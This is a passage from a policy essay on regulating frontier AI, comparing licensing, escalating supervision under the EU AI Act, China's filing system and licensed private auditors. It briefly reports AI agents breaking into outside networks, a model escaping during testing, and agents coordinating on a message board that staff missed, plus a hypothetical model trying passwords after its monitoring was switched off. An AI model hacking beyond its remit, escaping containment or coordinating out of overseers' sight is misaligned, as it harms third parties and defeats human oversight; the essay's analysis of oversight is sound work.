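- **Changes:** Tarn needs new approval for a substantial modification. The FRONTIER Act uses this term for significant changes in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of its weights, that call for a new risk assessment. Security repairs can go ahead at once.
- **Time limits:** The agency decides on a release within 30 days, and Tarn can ask a court to compel a decision after that. Each permission expires after a year unless the agency renews it.
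- **Suspension:** The agency can suspend a feature, a model or a training run if Tarn breaches a condition, withholds information or has a serious incident it cannot explain.
- **Revocation:** Tarn loses its licence for false evidence, repeated serious breaches or a lasting inability to secure its models.

The FRONTIER Act applies its main duties to companies that have both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a laboratory that spends billions before selling anything would be exempt. The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. This seems backwards, because better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less computing power. Under the 2025 bill, any change to the definition would need a joint resolution of Congress.

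Proposals differ most on whether to license training. A release licence is simpler and resembles the approval of medicines, but it does not cover models that a developer uses only internally. Anderljung and colleagues give two more reasons to license training: thieves can steal a model before release, and internal testing blurs the line between development and deployment. Regulating research has precedents. American builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

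A government could also introduce the training licence gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval for particular runs. Officials would get some practice before they had to refuse anything. But this approach is slow, and a government that believes dangerous models are a year away may not want to spend that year on notification alone.

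### One model under the licence

Tarn already holds a company licence when it plans a new model, Heron, in January. It submits a safety case for the training run, and the agency approves it after Tarn agrees to disconnect one test environment from the internet.

In May, Tarn applies to release Heron. An outside evaluator finds that the model can break into 3 of 20 practice networks without help. The agency grants conditional approval, where a simple rule might have required refusal. Tarn may offer Heron through its own servers but may not release the weights. Only vetted security firms get the full hacking abilities, and software must monitor every session in which Heron acts on other computers.

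In August, Tarn adds a feature that lets Heron work unattended for several days. The monitoring software slows these sessions down, so an engineering team turns it off for them. Nobody asks the agency for approval. Nine days later a customer complains that Heron has been trying passwords on a supplier's website, and the agency asks for the logs, which show both the new feature and the missing monitoring.

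The agency suspends the feature the same day, leaving the rest of Heron on sale. It can do so because Tarn made a substantial modification without approval and broke a condition, so it does not have to prove that Heron is dangerous or that the supplier suffered harm. If the feature brings in a third of Heron's profit, Tarn loses about $6.4 million a day. Tarn restores the monitoring, passes a new test and gets the feature back after 12 days, having lost about $77 million. A fine of $250,000 a day, as in the Schatz-Warner bill, would have come to $3 million over those 12 days.

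The licence made the violation easy to prove and expensive to continue, but it did nothing to detect the violation, which a customer discovered. If Tarn had altered the logs before handing them over, the agency would have had grounds to revoke the licence, but only if it noticed the changes.

### China's permission system

China already runs a permission system for public AI services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and an official filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Although the word "filing" suggests a notification, a provider needs the authorities' acceptance before it launches. The process has roughly four steps:

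1. The provider assesses its own service against a technical standard.
2. It submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, along with its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials review and test the service, then pass the application to the national office.
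4. If the national office accepts it, the service receives a filing number and appears on a public list.

China's cybersecurity standards committee published an unusually precise standard, TC260-003, in 2024. Providers must inspect at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 test questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

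The Cyberspace Administration reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Local offices had also registered 105 applications built on approved models by the end of 2024. But approval can be slow and opaque. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024), an employee of one AI company said its model failed the first time for unclear reasons and the whole process took months.

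Officials can order the provider of an unfiled service to correct the violation or suspend the service, and can have foreign services blocked. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing warned a company for offering ChatGPT on its website without a security assessment and told it to stop. App stores also help enforce the rules. Apple removed more than a hundred AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the rules took effect.

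China's experience shows that a state can process hundreds of applications and keep most unapproved services out of ordinary distribution. It is much weaker evidence that a licence would prevent catastrophes. The assessment largely tests the content of a model's output, and the first category of prohibited content is violations of "core socialist values". A 90% pass mark may be tolerable for screening such content, but it would be far too low for a model that can help make biological weapons. China's rules also exempt research and internal use, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

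### Is there anything to test against?

Many critics of licensing doubt that anyone knows how to test whether a model is safe. The most careful treatment is *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively on the US Food and Drug Administration, and Carson Ezell. They study approval regulation, in which a government licence depends at least partly on the results of required experiments. It works best when officials can define the product, experiments can reveal its likely harms, those harms stay reasonably contained, and an identifiable company controls the product. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI fitted on any of these points. The position in late 2026 is mixed:

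| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI in 2026? |
|---|---|
| Officials can define the product | Partly. They can identify a set of weights, but new tools and features change what the same weights can do. |
| Experiments can reveal the likely harms | Partly for hacking, where evaluators can set practice targets. Much less for loss of control or harms nobody has yet observed. |
| Harms stay reasonably contained | No. The summer's break-ins hit organisations that had no part in the tests, and copies of a model can spread. |
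| An identifiable company controls the product | Mostly, while the model stays on the developer's servers. Not after it releases the weights. |

A trial of a dangerous model can injure people outside the trial, which counts against relying on a medical-style trial but is also a reason to require permission before one begins. The second condition is the hardest to satisfy because regulators have no record of catastrophes against which to check their tests. Baker Botts notes that none of the recently disclosed incidents caused widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion.

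Supporters of licensing can reply that an agency could check whether Tarn ran specified tests, whether the model crossed a specified threshold, and whether the promised safeguards work, without having to certify the model as safe. This is a good reply for hacking and for security measures. For dangers that no test can yet measure, the agency would have to either refuse every model or approve models without evidence that they are safe. Putting the burden of proof on the developer would not produce the missing science. Carpenter and Ezell recommend first learning from other forms of AI regulation and improving the tests, which is close to what the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill attempts.

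An agency without agreed tests may also act arbitrarily. The June order against Anthropic followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised it as arbitrary.

### Protection for incumbents

Altman's enthusiasm for licensing in 2023 led many people to suspect that OpenAI wanted to use it to keep competitors out. Compliance has a fixed cost, which is a greater burden for small companies. A $20 million application would take 0.03% of annual revenue from a company earning $70 billion and 40% from one earning $50 million.

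A high threshold deals with much of this. A company that needs a licence because it has spent $1 billion on AI can afford another $20 million. Delay is a bigger problem. A company that spends $1 billion over three years spends about $51 million during an eight-week delay. An established company can keep selling its existing model while it waits, but a challenger awaiting its first approval has nothing to sell.

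Large developers' influence over the rules may matter even more. They have the most experts and can offer officials well-paid jobs, so they could get their own internal practices adopted as the standard. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that an agency without enough expertise is prone to capture. Among other measures, they suggest making officials wait before working for companies they regulated, rotating staff, subsidising smaller applicants and involving a wide range of groups in writing the rules. These would help, though a government short of AI experts may find it difficult to bar those it hires from working in the industry afterwards.

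Altman's change of position is modest evidence against the simplest version of the suspicion. If licensing clearly favoured OpenAI, he would have had good reason to keep asking for it in 2025. But the political climate had also changed, and OpenAI might still benefit from licensing even though he no longer asks for it.

### The price of delay

On Tarn's figures, an eight-week review costs about $1.1 billion in profit. The review would have to reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by about 1.1 percentage points to be justified on financial grounds alone. This calculation is crude, because some of Tarn's lost profit would go to competitors, and because users would lose the benefits of a better model. Still, it suggests that long reviews make sense only for models with a realistic chance of causing enormous harm.

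Agencies also have an incentive to move too slowly, because the public will blame them for a disaster caused by a model they approved but will rarely notice the benefits of one they delayed. Setting a deadline for decisions helps, as does reviewing evidence during training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* points out that companies already plan and check large training runs extensively, which means much of the paperwork need not add to the wait. Neither measure works if the agency has too few qualified staff, because a 30-day deadline would then produce hasty approvals or reflexive refusals.

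### Open weights and developers abroad

Suspending or revoking a licence is useless once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone may have a copy. A regulator can therefore act only before the first release, which is an argument for requiring a licence, although critics infer from the same problem that licensing cannot handle open models. The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts an open release as deployment because a regulator cannot act afterwards. An agency could reasonably demand stronger evidence for an open release than for a service that Tarn can switch off. This would burden researchers and small companies that depend on open models, and a national licence could not stop people from downloading weights published by a foreign developer.

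A developer might also move abroad to avoid the licence. That would gain it little if the licence applied to sales, because it would need permission to sell to American customers wherever it was based. A training licence is easier to escape, since the developer could train a model in another country and use it only there.

One proposed remedy is to enforce the licence through the chips themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that would not perform very large training runs without a cryptographic licence, a digital key that expires. The authority could revoke permission by not renewing the key. The same mechanism could let it shut off all use of the chips remotely, which is a lot of power to give one government, and it would not affect chips that developers already own. Until such hardware is widespread, a training licence depends on cooperation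 between the few countries that have the necessary data centres, or on developers deciding that avoiding a review is not worth the staff, chips and customers they would lose by moving abroad.

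## The case for constant supervision with escalating sanctions

Tarn switched off Heron's monitoring in August, and officials found out nine days later, only because a customer complained. The licence let them act on the day they found out. Supervision aims to shorten the delay before that. Officials examine the company continuously, ask about anything that looks wrong, and can demand corrections before they have proved a violation.

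### Persuasion backed by a threat

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out the best-known theory of how such officials should behave. One company may break a rule because it misunderstood it, another because its security team is disorganised, and a third because it calculated that breaking it was profitable. Officials usually cannot tell from outside which reason applies, so Ayres and Braithwaite advise them to treat the company as well-meaning at first and watch how it reacts. If it fixes the problem, the matter ends. If it stalls, officials issue a warning, then a fine, and eventually suspend or revoke its permission to operate. They return to milder measures once the company cooperates. The sequence forms a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom.

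Persuasion only works if the company believes something worse could follow. Suppose officials ask Tarn to run a missing test on a model it already sells, and complying would cost $30 million. The model earns Tarn about $19 million a day. If a fifth of that comes from Europe, a 90-day ban there would cost about $350 million. Tarn does better to comply if it thinks there is more than a 9% chance that refusing will lead to the ban. Officials may never have to use the ban, which is why Ayres and Braithwaite call such a sanction a "benign big gun". If the worst officials could do were impose a $1 million penalty, Tarn would refuse even if it were certain to be penalised.

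The sequence also fails if it doesn't start with persuasion, because a regulator that prosecutes every violation soon runs out of staff. Suppose a regulator learns of 100 violations a year and can handle 12 formal cases. If it never tries a letter first, each violator faces a 12% chance of prosecution. If letters resolve 80 of the violations, the regulator can prosecute 12 of the remaining 20, so a company that ignores its letter faces a 60% chance and has a good reason to answer it. But if companies notice that nothing happens to those who resist, and only 20 letters work, the chance drops to 15% and resistance becomes even more attractive. Punishing every first offence would also discourage voluntary reports like those that OpenAI and Anthropic published this summer.

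A regulator also needs sanctions between a warning letter and a total ban, because it will not impose a ban over a late document, and the company knows it. The Campbell review's finding in favour of combined measures is consistent with this.

One objection is that a frontier model could do enormous harm while officials are still trying persuasion. A sensible version of the theory therefore lets them start with severe sanctions when the danger is imminent. Another objection is that officials who spend years in friendly conversation with a company may come to share its views. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue. This is harder for frontier AI, where the relevant files may explain how to break into a computer network.

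### What extra inspections achieved in Gujarat

Constant supervision takes a lot of staff time, so it matters whether more inspections lead to better behaviour. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The regulator roughly doubled the rate of inspections for a randomly chosen half of 960 industrial plants over about two years. It had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing which plants to visit, as it normally did.

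The inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but compliance rose only slightly and average emissions did not fall by a statistically significant amount. This is probably because most of the additional violations were modest. The regulator reserved severe penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme polluters, and random visits found few of those.

Duflo and her colleagues then used a model of the regulator's behaviour to separate the effect of the number of visits from that of choosing where to go. Left to its own judgement, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year and the ones it thought dirtiest up to ten times. They estimate that visits chosen this way reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. This estimate depends on the model as well as the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that doubling the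 visits achieved little. The regulator also had poor information about which plants were polluting, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

The experiment supports giving supervisors discretion. But Gujarat's inspectors could draw on experience with hundreds of similar plants, while AI supervisors deal with perhaps ten companies and have very little history to learn from. They mainly choose which training runs, tools and teams to examine inside each company. Officials can also misuse discretion to spare a company they like, so a few random checks are still worthwhile even if they find less. The weak result in Gujarat also suggests that a regulator which finds many small faults and does little about them will not change much.

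### The European Union's powers, step by step

The EU's AI Act comes closest to applying this theory to frontier developers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Joel Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers as designed to escalate in sequence.

They can begin with a conversation, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. If that does not settle the matter, Article 91 lets the Commission demand Tarn's documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must give the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for wrong or incomplete answers, as set out in a legal briefing on Mondaq.

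If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows officials to test the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do so. They can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, outside experts who advise the AI Office. The Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on an alert, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

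The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials evaluating Tarn's model demand access to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model. They can inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, and can ask for every level of access that Tarn's own employees have. They can also make Tarn switch off any logging of what they do. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, supported this power because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model to them. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with Tarn or another provider in at least the preceding 12 months.

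Next, under Article 93, the Commission can require Tarn to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. In the most extreme case, it can require Tarn to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Tarn can try to avoid this by offering commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and end the case without finding a violation.

Officials can skip steps in an emergency. The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence suggests an infringement. This strong power might not survive a legal challenge. The regulation rests on two articles of the Act that deal with how the Commission conducts evaluations and proceedings, so a provider could argue that they do not authorise a ban.

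Tarn has rights throughout. Article 94 gives it the protections of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which include reasons for a decision, information about remedies and normally at least ten working days to respond before it is made. Before fining Tarn, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. Tarn receives every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually read the full file. If fined, Tarn can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

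The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and the period pauses while a court considers the case. These limits give the Commission time to be thorough, but they do not require it to act quickly, even though the model in question may be obsolete within a year.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

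The Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in 2025 that explains how to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but must find its own way to prove that it meets them. Christoph reports that the Commission promises signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. The Commission can also consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. In the theory's terms, signing is an early act of cooperation that keeps the company near the bottom of the pyramid.

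Signatories take on fairly demanding obligations in return. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must write a safety framework before releasing a model and decide whether its risks are acceptable before continuing development or deployment. Much of this resembles what a licence applicant would have to show, but under the code the company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable and goes ahead without waiting for an official to agree.

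### The record so far

The AI Office spent the year before it gained its powers in informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes. The formal record is still short:

- **31 July 2026:** Commission officials confirmed that they were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.
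- **2 August:** The Commission's powers to investigate, order corrections and fine took effect.
- **Late August:** The AI Office sent its first formal requests. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues.
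- **9 October:** The Scientific Panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models.
- **14 October:** Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin relates.
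- **24 November:** The Commission received the companies' replies. It had sent two requests to each, asking how many incidents there were, which ones affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since, according to KultureGeek.
- **4 December:** Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings but had not opened them.

So far this follows the pyramid closely. Officials first talked to companies, then asked for documents, and made the requests formal when the voluntary answers fell short. They were also stricter with the 30 companies that had ignored the informal dialogues than with those that had taken part.

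The pace is less encouraging, since 124 days passed between 2 August and Bloomberg's report. On Tarn's figures, a developer earns more from a model in that time than the maximum fine of $2.1 billion, so one that expects every step to take months can profit from resisting. Such a delay is not unusual for the European Commission. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest online platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X that December and fined it €120 million in December 2025. If an AI case opened in January 2027 took as long, the decision would come at the start of 2029.

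But a fine is not the only possible result, and the companies may change their behaviour well before a decision. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

The Commission may lose its first case over the Act's scope. Article 2(8), as quoted by Apollo Research, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market or goes into service. Read literally, the exemption seems to cover the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

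One reply from the Commission's side comes from an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing but holds that they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This is attractive as policy, because it is hard to see why a break-in should matter less when the model responsible is unreleased, but it is weaker as law because the testing exemption has no explicit exception for escapes. The closest is a sentence in the same paragraph as the exemption, which excludes "testing in real world conditions" from it. OpenAI could reply that this phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and that it had been trying to keep the agents inside.

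A stronger argument is based on the company's duties for the models it already sells. The duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks extends to risks that stem from development. Pistillo (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, notes in the legal analysis *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Code of Practice asks signatories to do this throughout the "entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. On this view, the violation would be a poor risk assessment, and the break-in would be evidence of it. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar argument. This argument would fit best if the model in the test was already on sale or was an early version of one that later went on sale. It fits badly if the model never left the company, because there may then be no covered model for the duty to apply to.

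Pistillo also distinguishes testing from internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model for its own work. He argues that the Act can apply once a company puts a system into service for its own use in the EU, or uses the system's output there, unless the system exists only for scientific research. Testing before that point would remain exempt. If OpenAI's staff in Europe were already using the model for ordinary work, OpenAI would find the exemption much harder to invoke. California's law avoids this problem by explicitly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

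The break-ins happened between April and July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so a company could also argue that a fine for that period would be retroactive. The Commission could answer by focusing on failures that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that the company still had not corrected.

The literal reading of the exemption seems stronger for a purely internal model, while the Commission has a reasonable case for any model that was on the European market. A court defeat would do more damage than the loss of one fine, because developers would learn that officials have no authority over the stage at which the summer's incidents happened, and would be much less likely to heed friendly requests about it.

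### Staff, access to models and American pressure

The AI Office has 145 staff in six teams, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

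These are small numbers for continuous supervision. Assigning six people to each of six leading developers would take up half of the 72 people in the two teams, leaving 36 for all other work, including reading replies from the 30 companies that owe summaries of their training data. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models, which the Gujarat study would also suggest. Officials can get some help from insiders. Engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report a provider through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission.

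Access to models was a more obvious weakness before August. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic had met officials four or five times about Mythos, the model that set off the debate over AI-driven hacking, but had not agreed to let them test it. Britain's AI Security Institute was then the only public body that had tested Mythos directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said the Commission would ensure access "if needed" once its powers began in August (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Anthropic agreed to share the model in June.

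Persuasion seems to have worked here because a stronger power was coming, though Anthropic may simply have needed time to arrange secure access. The Commission can now compel access, but a company can still be slow and unhelpful without quite refusing, because the Commission will depend on the company's engineers to explain unfamiliar systems and keep them running during a test.

Political pressure most affects the sanctions at the top of the pyramid. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and, according to The Next Web, threatened "substantial" tariffs. The EU sells roughly €500 billion of goods to the United States each year, so a tariff increase of one percentage point would cost about €5 billion, more than twice the largest fine Tarn could face.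 American customers would bear part of that cost, but a commissioner might still hesitate to impose the fine.

The Google fine is evidence that Brussels acts despite such threats, but withdrawing a leading American model would be a much bigger step than a fine, and European companies that depend on the model would object too. In the earlier example, Tarn cooperated only if it saw more than a 9% chance of a ban. If it believes Washington has reduced that chance to 2%, it will refuse the $30 million test, however reasonable the officials are. A shorter ban on new customers, or on one dangerous feature, would cost Tarn less but might be a better threat because officials would be more willing to carry it out.

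### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators working inside a developer, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, could do much of what an understaffed AI Office cannot. But the pledges are voluntary, so what the evaluators may see, report and stop depends on their agreements with the companies.

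To be useful, evaluators would need to see internal training and testing as well as finished products. At OpenAI, that would have meant access to the logs of the research models, where agents had been using their message board since May. Access alone may not be enough, since OpenAI's own staff missed the board's significance. Evaluators would also need the time and authority to ask other teams about the board.

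Who receives their reports matters at least as much. If they report only to management, management can miss their warnings too. A duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office within, say, 72 hours would have given it in July some of the information it received on 24 November. Companies will reasonably want to protect trade secrets and details of unpatched security flaws, but that is a reason to keep reports to a regulator confidential, not to forgo them. If an agreement doesn't provide for reports to officials, an evaluator working under contract could probably still use the EU's anonymous channel.

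The power to stop a training run is the hardest to grant, because a false alarm could waste days of expensive computing and a company will be reluctant to let an outsider take that risk. A limited version seems workable, in which an evaluator could pause a run for 24 hours and a senior executive could overrule the pause only in writing, with a copy to the regulator. The executive would still make the final decision but could not later claim to have been unaware of the evaluator's concern.

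A company can abandon a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, and it will be most inconvenient when an evaluator wants to stop a valuable training run. The EU could address this through its power to accept commitments. If the Commission opens proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic could offer embedded evaluators as part of a settlement, with the evaluators' access, reporting duties and power to pause training written into a binding decision. The Commission could then reopen the case if either company broke the terms.

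## The case for licensed private auditors

The AI Office has too few people to examine every developer continuously, and the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host depend on contracts the companies can end. Some people therefore want governments to license private auditors. Tarn would have to hire one to test its models and inspect its safety practices. The government would decide which organisations receive licences and revoke the licences of those that do the work badly.

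*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) makes the fullest argument for licensed private auditors. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate. They first set out the idea in December 2019, in the preprint *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), and a law journal published the current version in 2026.

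Proponents of licensed private auditors start from two problems. First, legislators can write that a model must be safe or fair, but they can't turn those words into something an engineer can measure. Second, governments have mostly hoped that industry standards bodies would do this, with poor results so far. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires a company to adopt an AI policy, set objectives and assess impacts, but leaves the technical detail to the company.

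The other problem is that some of these details are political. People disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for a more useful AI system, whereas nobody objected to engineers setting standards for screw threads, and everyone wanted to prevent steam boiler explosions. Hadfield and Clark think elected governments should decide how much AI risk to accept. The public also can't easily get access to the industry's standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen international AI standards, on terms that forbade them to share copies.

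### How a regulatory market would work

Under one proposal, the government sets the outcome that private regulators must achieve. This can be a number, such as the share of fraudulent transactions a bank approves, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents. Private regulators design the tests and get a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the government keeps auditing the regulators.

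Suppose the government decides that Tarn's models must not help unvetted users break into well-defended networks. One private regulator builds practice networks and has the models attack them. A competing regulator writes software that samples Tarn's live traffic for signs of hacking. If the software finds more problems at lower cost, other developers will switch to it, and officials don't have to know in advance which method is better. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would also be more powerful than ordinary auditors, because they could write their own detailed requirements and penalise violations.

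The main attraction is that developers' fees would pay for expertise that governments struggle to hire. Private regulators could also change their tests without waiting for a legislature, and could hold licences in several countries. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that campaigns hardest for the model, argues that writing perfect rules and leaving them unchanged won't work for a technology that changes this fast.

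The case for licensed private auditors is most convincing when the outcome they are meant to prevent happens often enough to count. A government can see every month whether a bank's private regulator is keeping fraud down. AI catastrophes are too rare for this, so officials would have to judge auditors by near misses and by repeating some of their tests. That would require some of the expertise the system was meant to spare the government from needing. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every circumstance.

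### Audits without licences, and licences without audits

California and Illinois have each enacted about half of such a system. California has rules for auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them, while Illinois requires audits but doesn't license the auditors.

California's Senate Bill 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates the status of independent verification organisation. A state agency must set the criteria by January 2028, covering technical expertise, methods and independence from the companies assessed. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending the status. These procedures must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence.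 BSA, a software industry group, objected that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications. The objection is fair, because the legislature left nearly all of them to the agency.

No developer has to use these organisations. The incentive is a modest advantage in court, where an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that a model caused harm. Under an earlier version of the bill, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Dropping the presumption weakened the reason to get certified, but it was probably wise. Protection from lawsuits is worth a lot of money, so companies would have looked for the auditor most willing to certify them.

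A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to join a public register from January 2029. Auditors may not check their own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They must keep their evidence for ten years. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way, so an auditor can join the company as soon as the audit ends.

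Illinois' SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the only one of the state laws to require audits. California and New York only ask developers to describe how they use outside assessors, as Latham & Watkins explain.

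The Illinois auditor mainly judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. Tarn can therefore pass the audit even if its framework sets a low standard. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have experience with specialists in frontier model safety and gives it access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. Tarn must publish the report within 30 days but may remove trade secrets and security details. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version.

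The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, would combine the two halves. It sorts developers by size:

- Large developers, the companies subject to the bill's main duties, would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks.
- Very large developers, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also face continuing assessment by licensed verifiers. According to BillTrack50, the verifiers would judge whether a framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk, which is a much harder question than whether the company follows it.

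Under the bill, as PolicyRisk summarises it, a federal under secretary would license the verifiers and could revoke a licence for a material misrepresentation or a loss of independence. A developer that breached the bill's ordinary duties could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would also have brought the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Trahan was rewriting it in November. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), the new version would override only weaker state laws and would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Trahan's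 Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. The revision would let states try stricter audits, which seems valuable while nobody knows which design works.

California may also complete its own system. On 18 November Newsom released the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, by four experts including Hadfield. It recommends an emergency shutdown power and compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, against baseline standards that the state would set (Random Lengths News). The state would license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to developers, according to CalMatters.

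The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is much less demanding. AP reported that the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that disliked its auditor's findings could dismiss the auditor, or stop using one altogether, without breaking any law.

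| Law or proposal | Must developers have an audit? | Who approves the auditor? | Who chooses and pays the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | A state agency designates verification organisations and registers compliance auditors | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | A federal under secretary, for the verifiers of very large developers | The developer, to judge by Fathom's description of a competitive market |
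| California's November recommendations | Yes | The state | The state might choose, and developers would pay fees |
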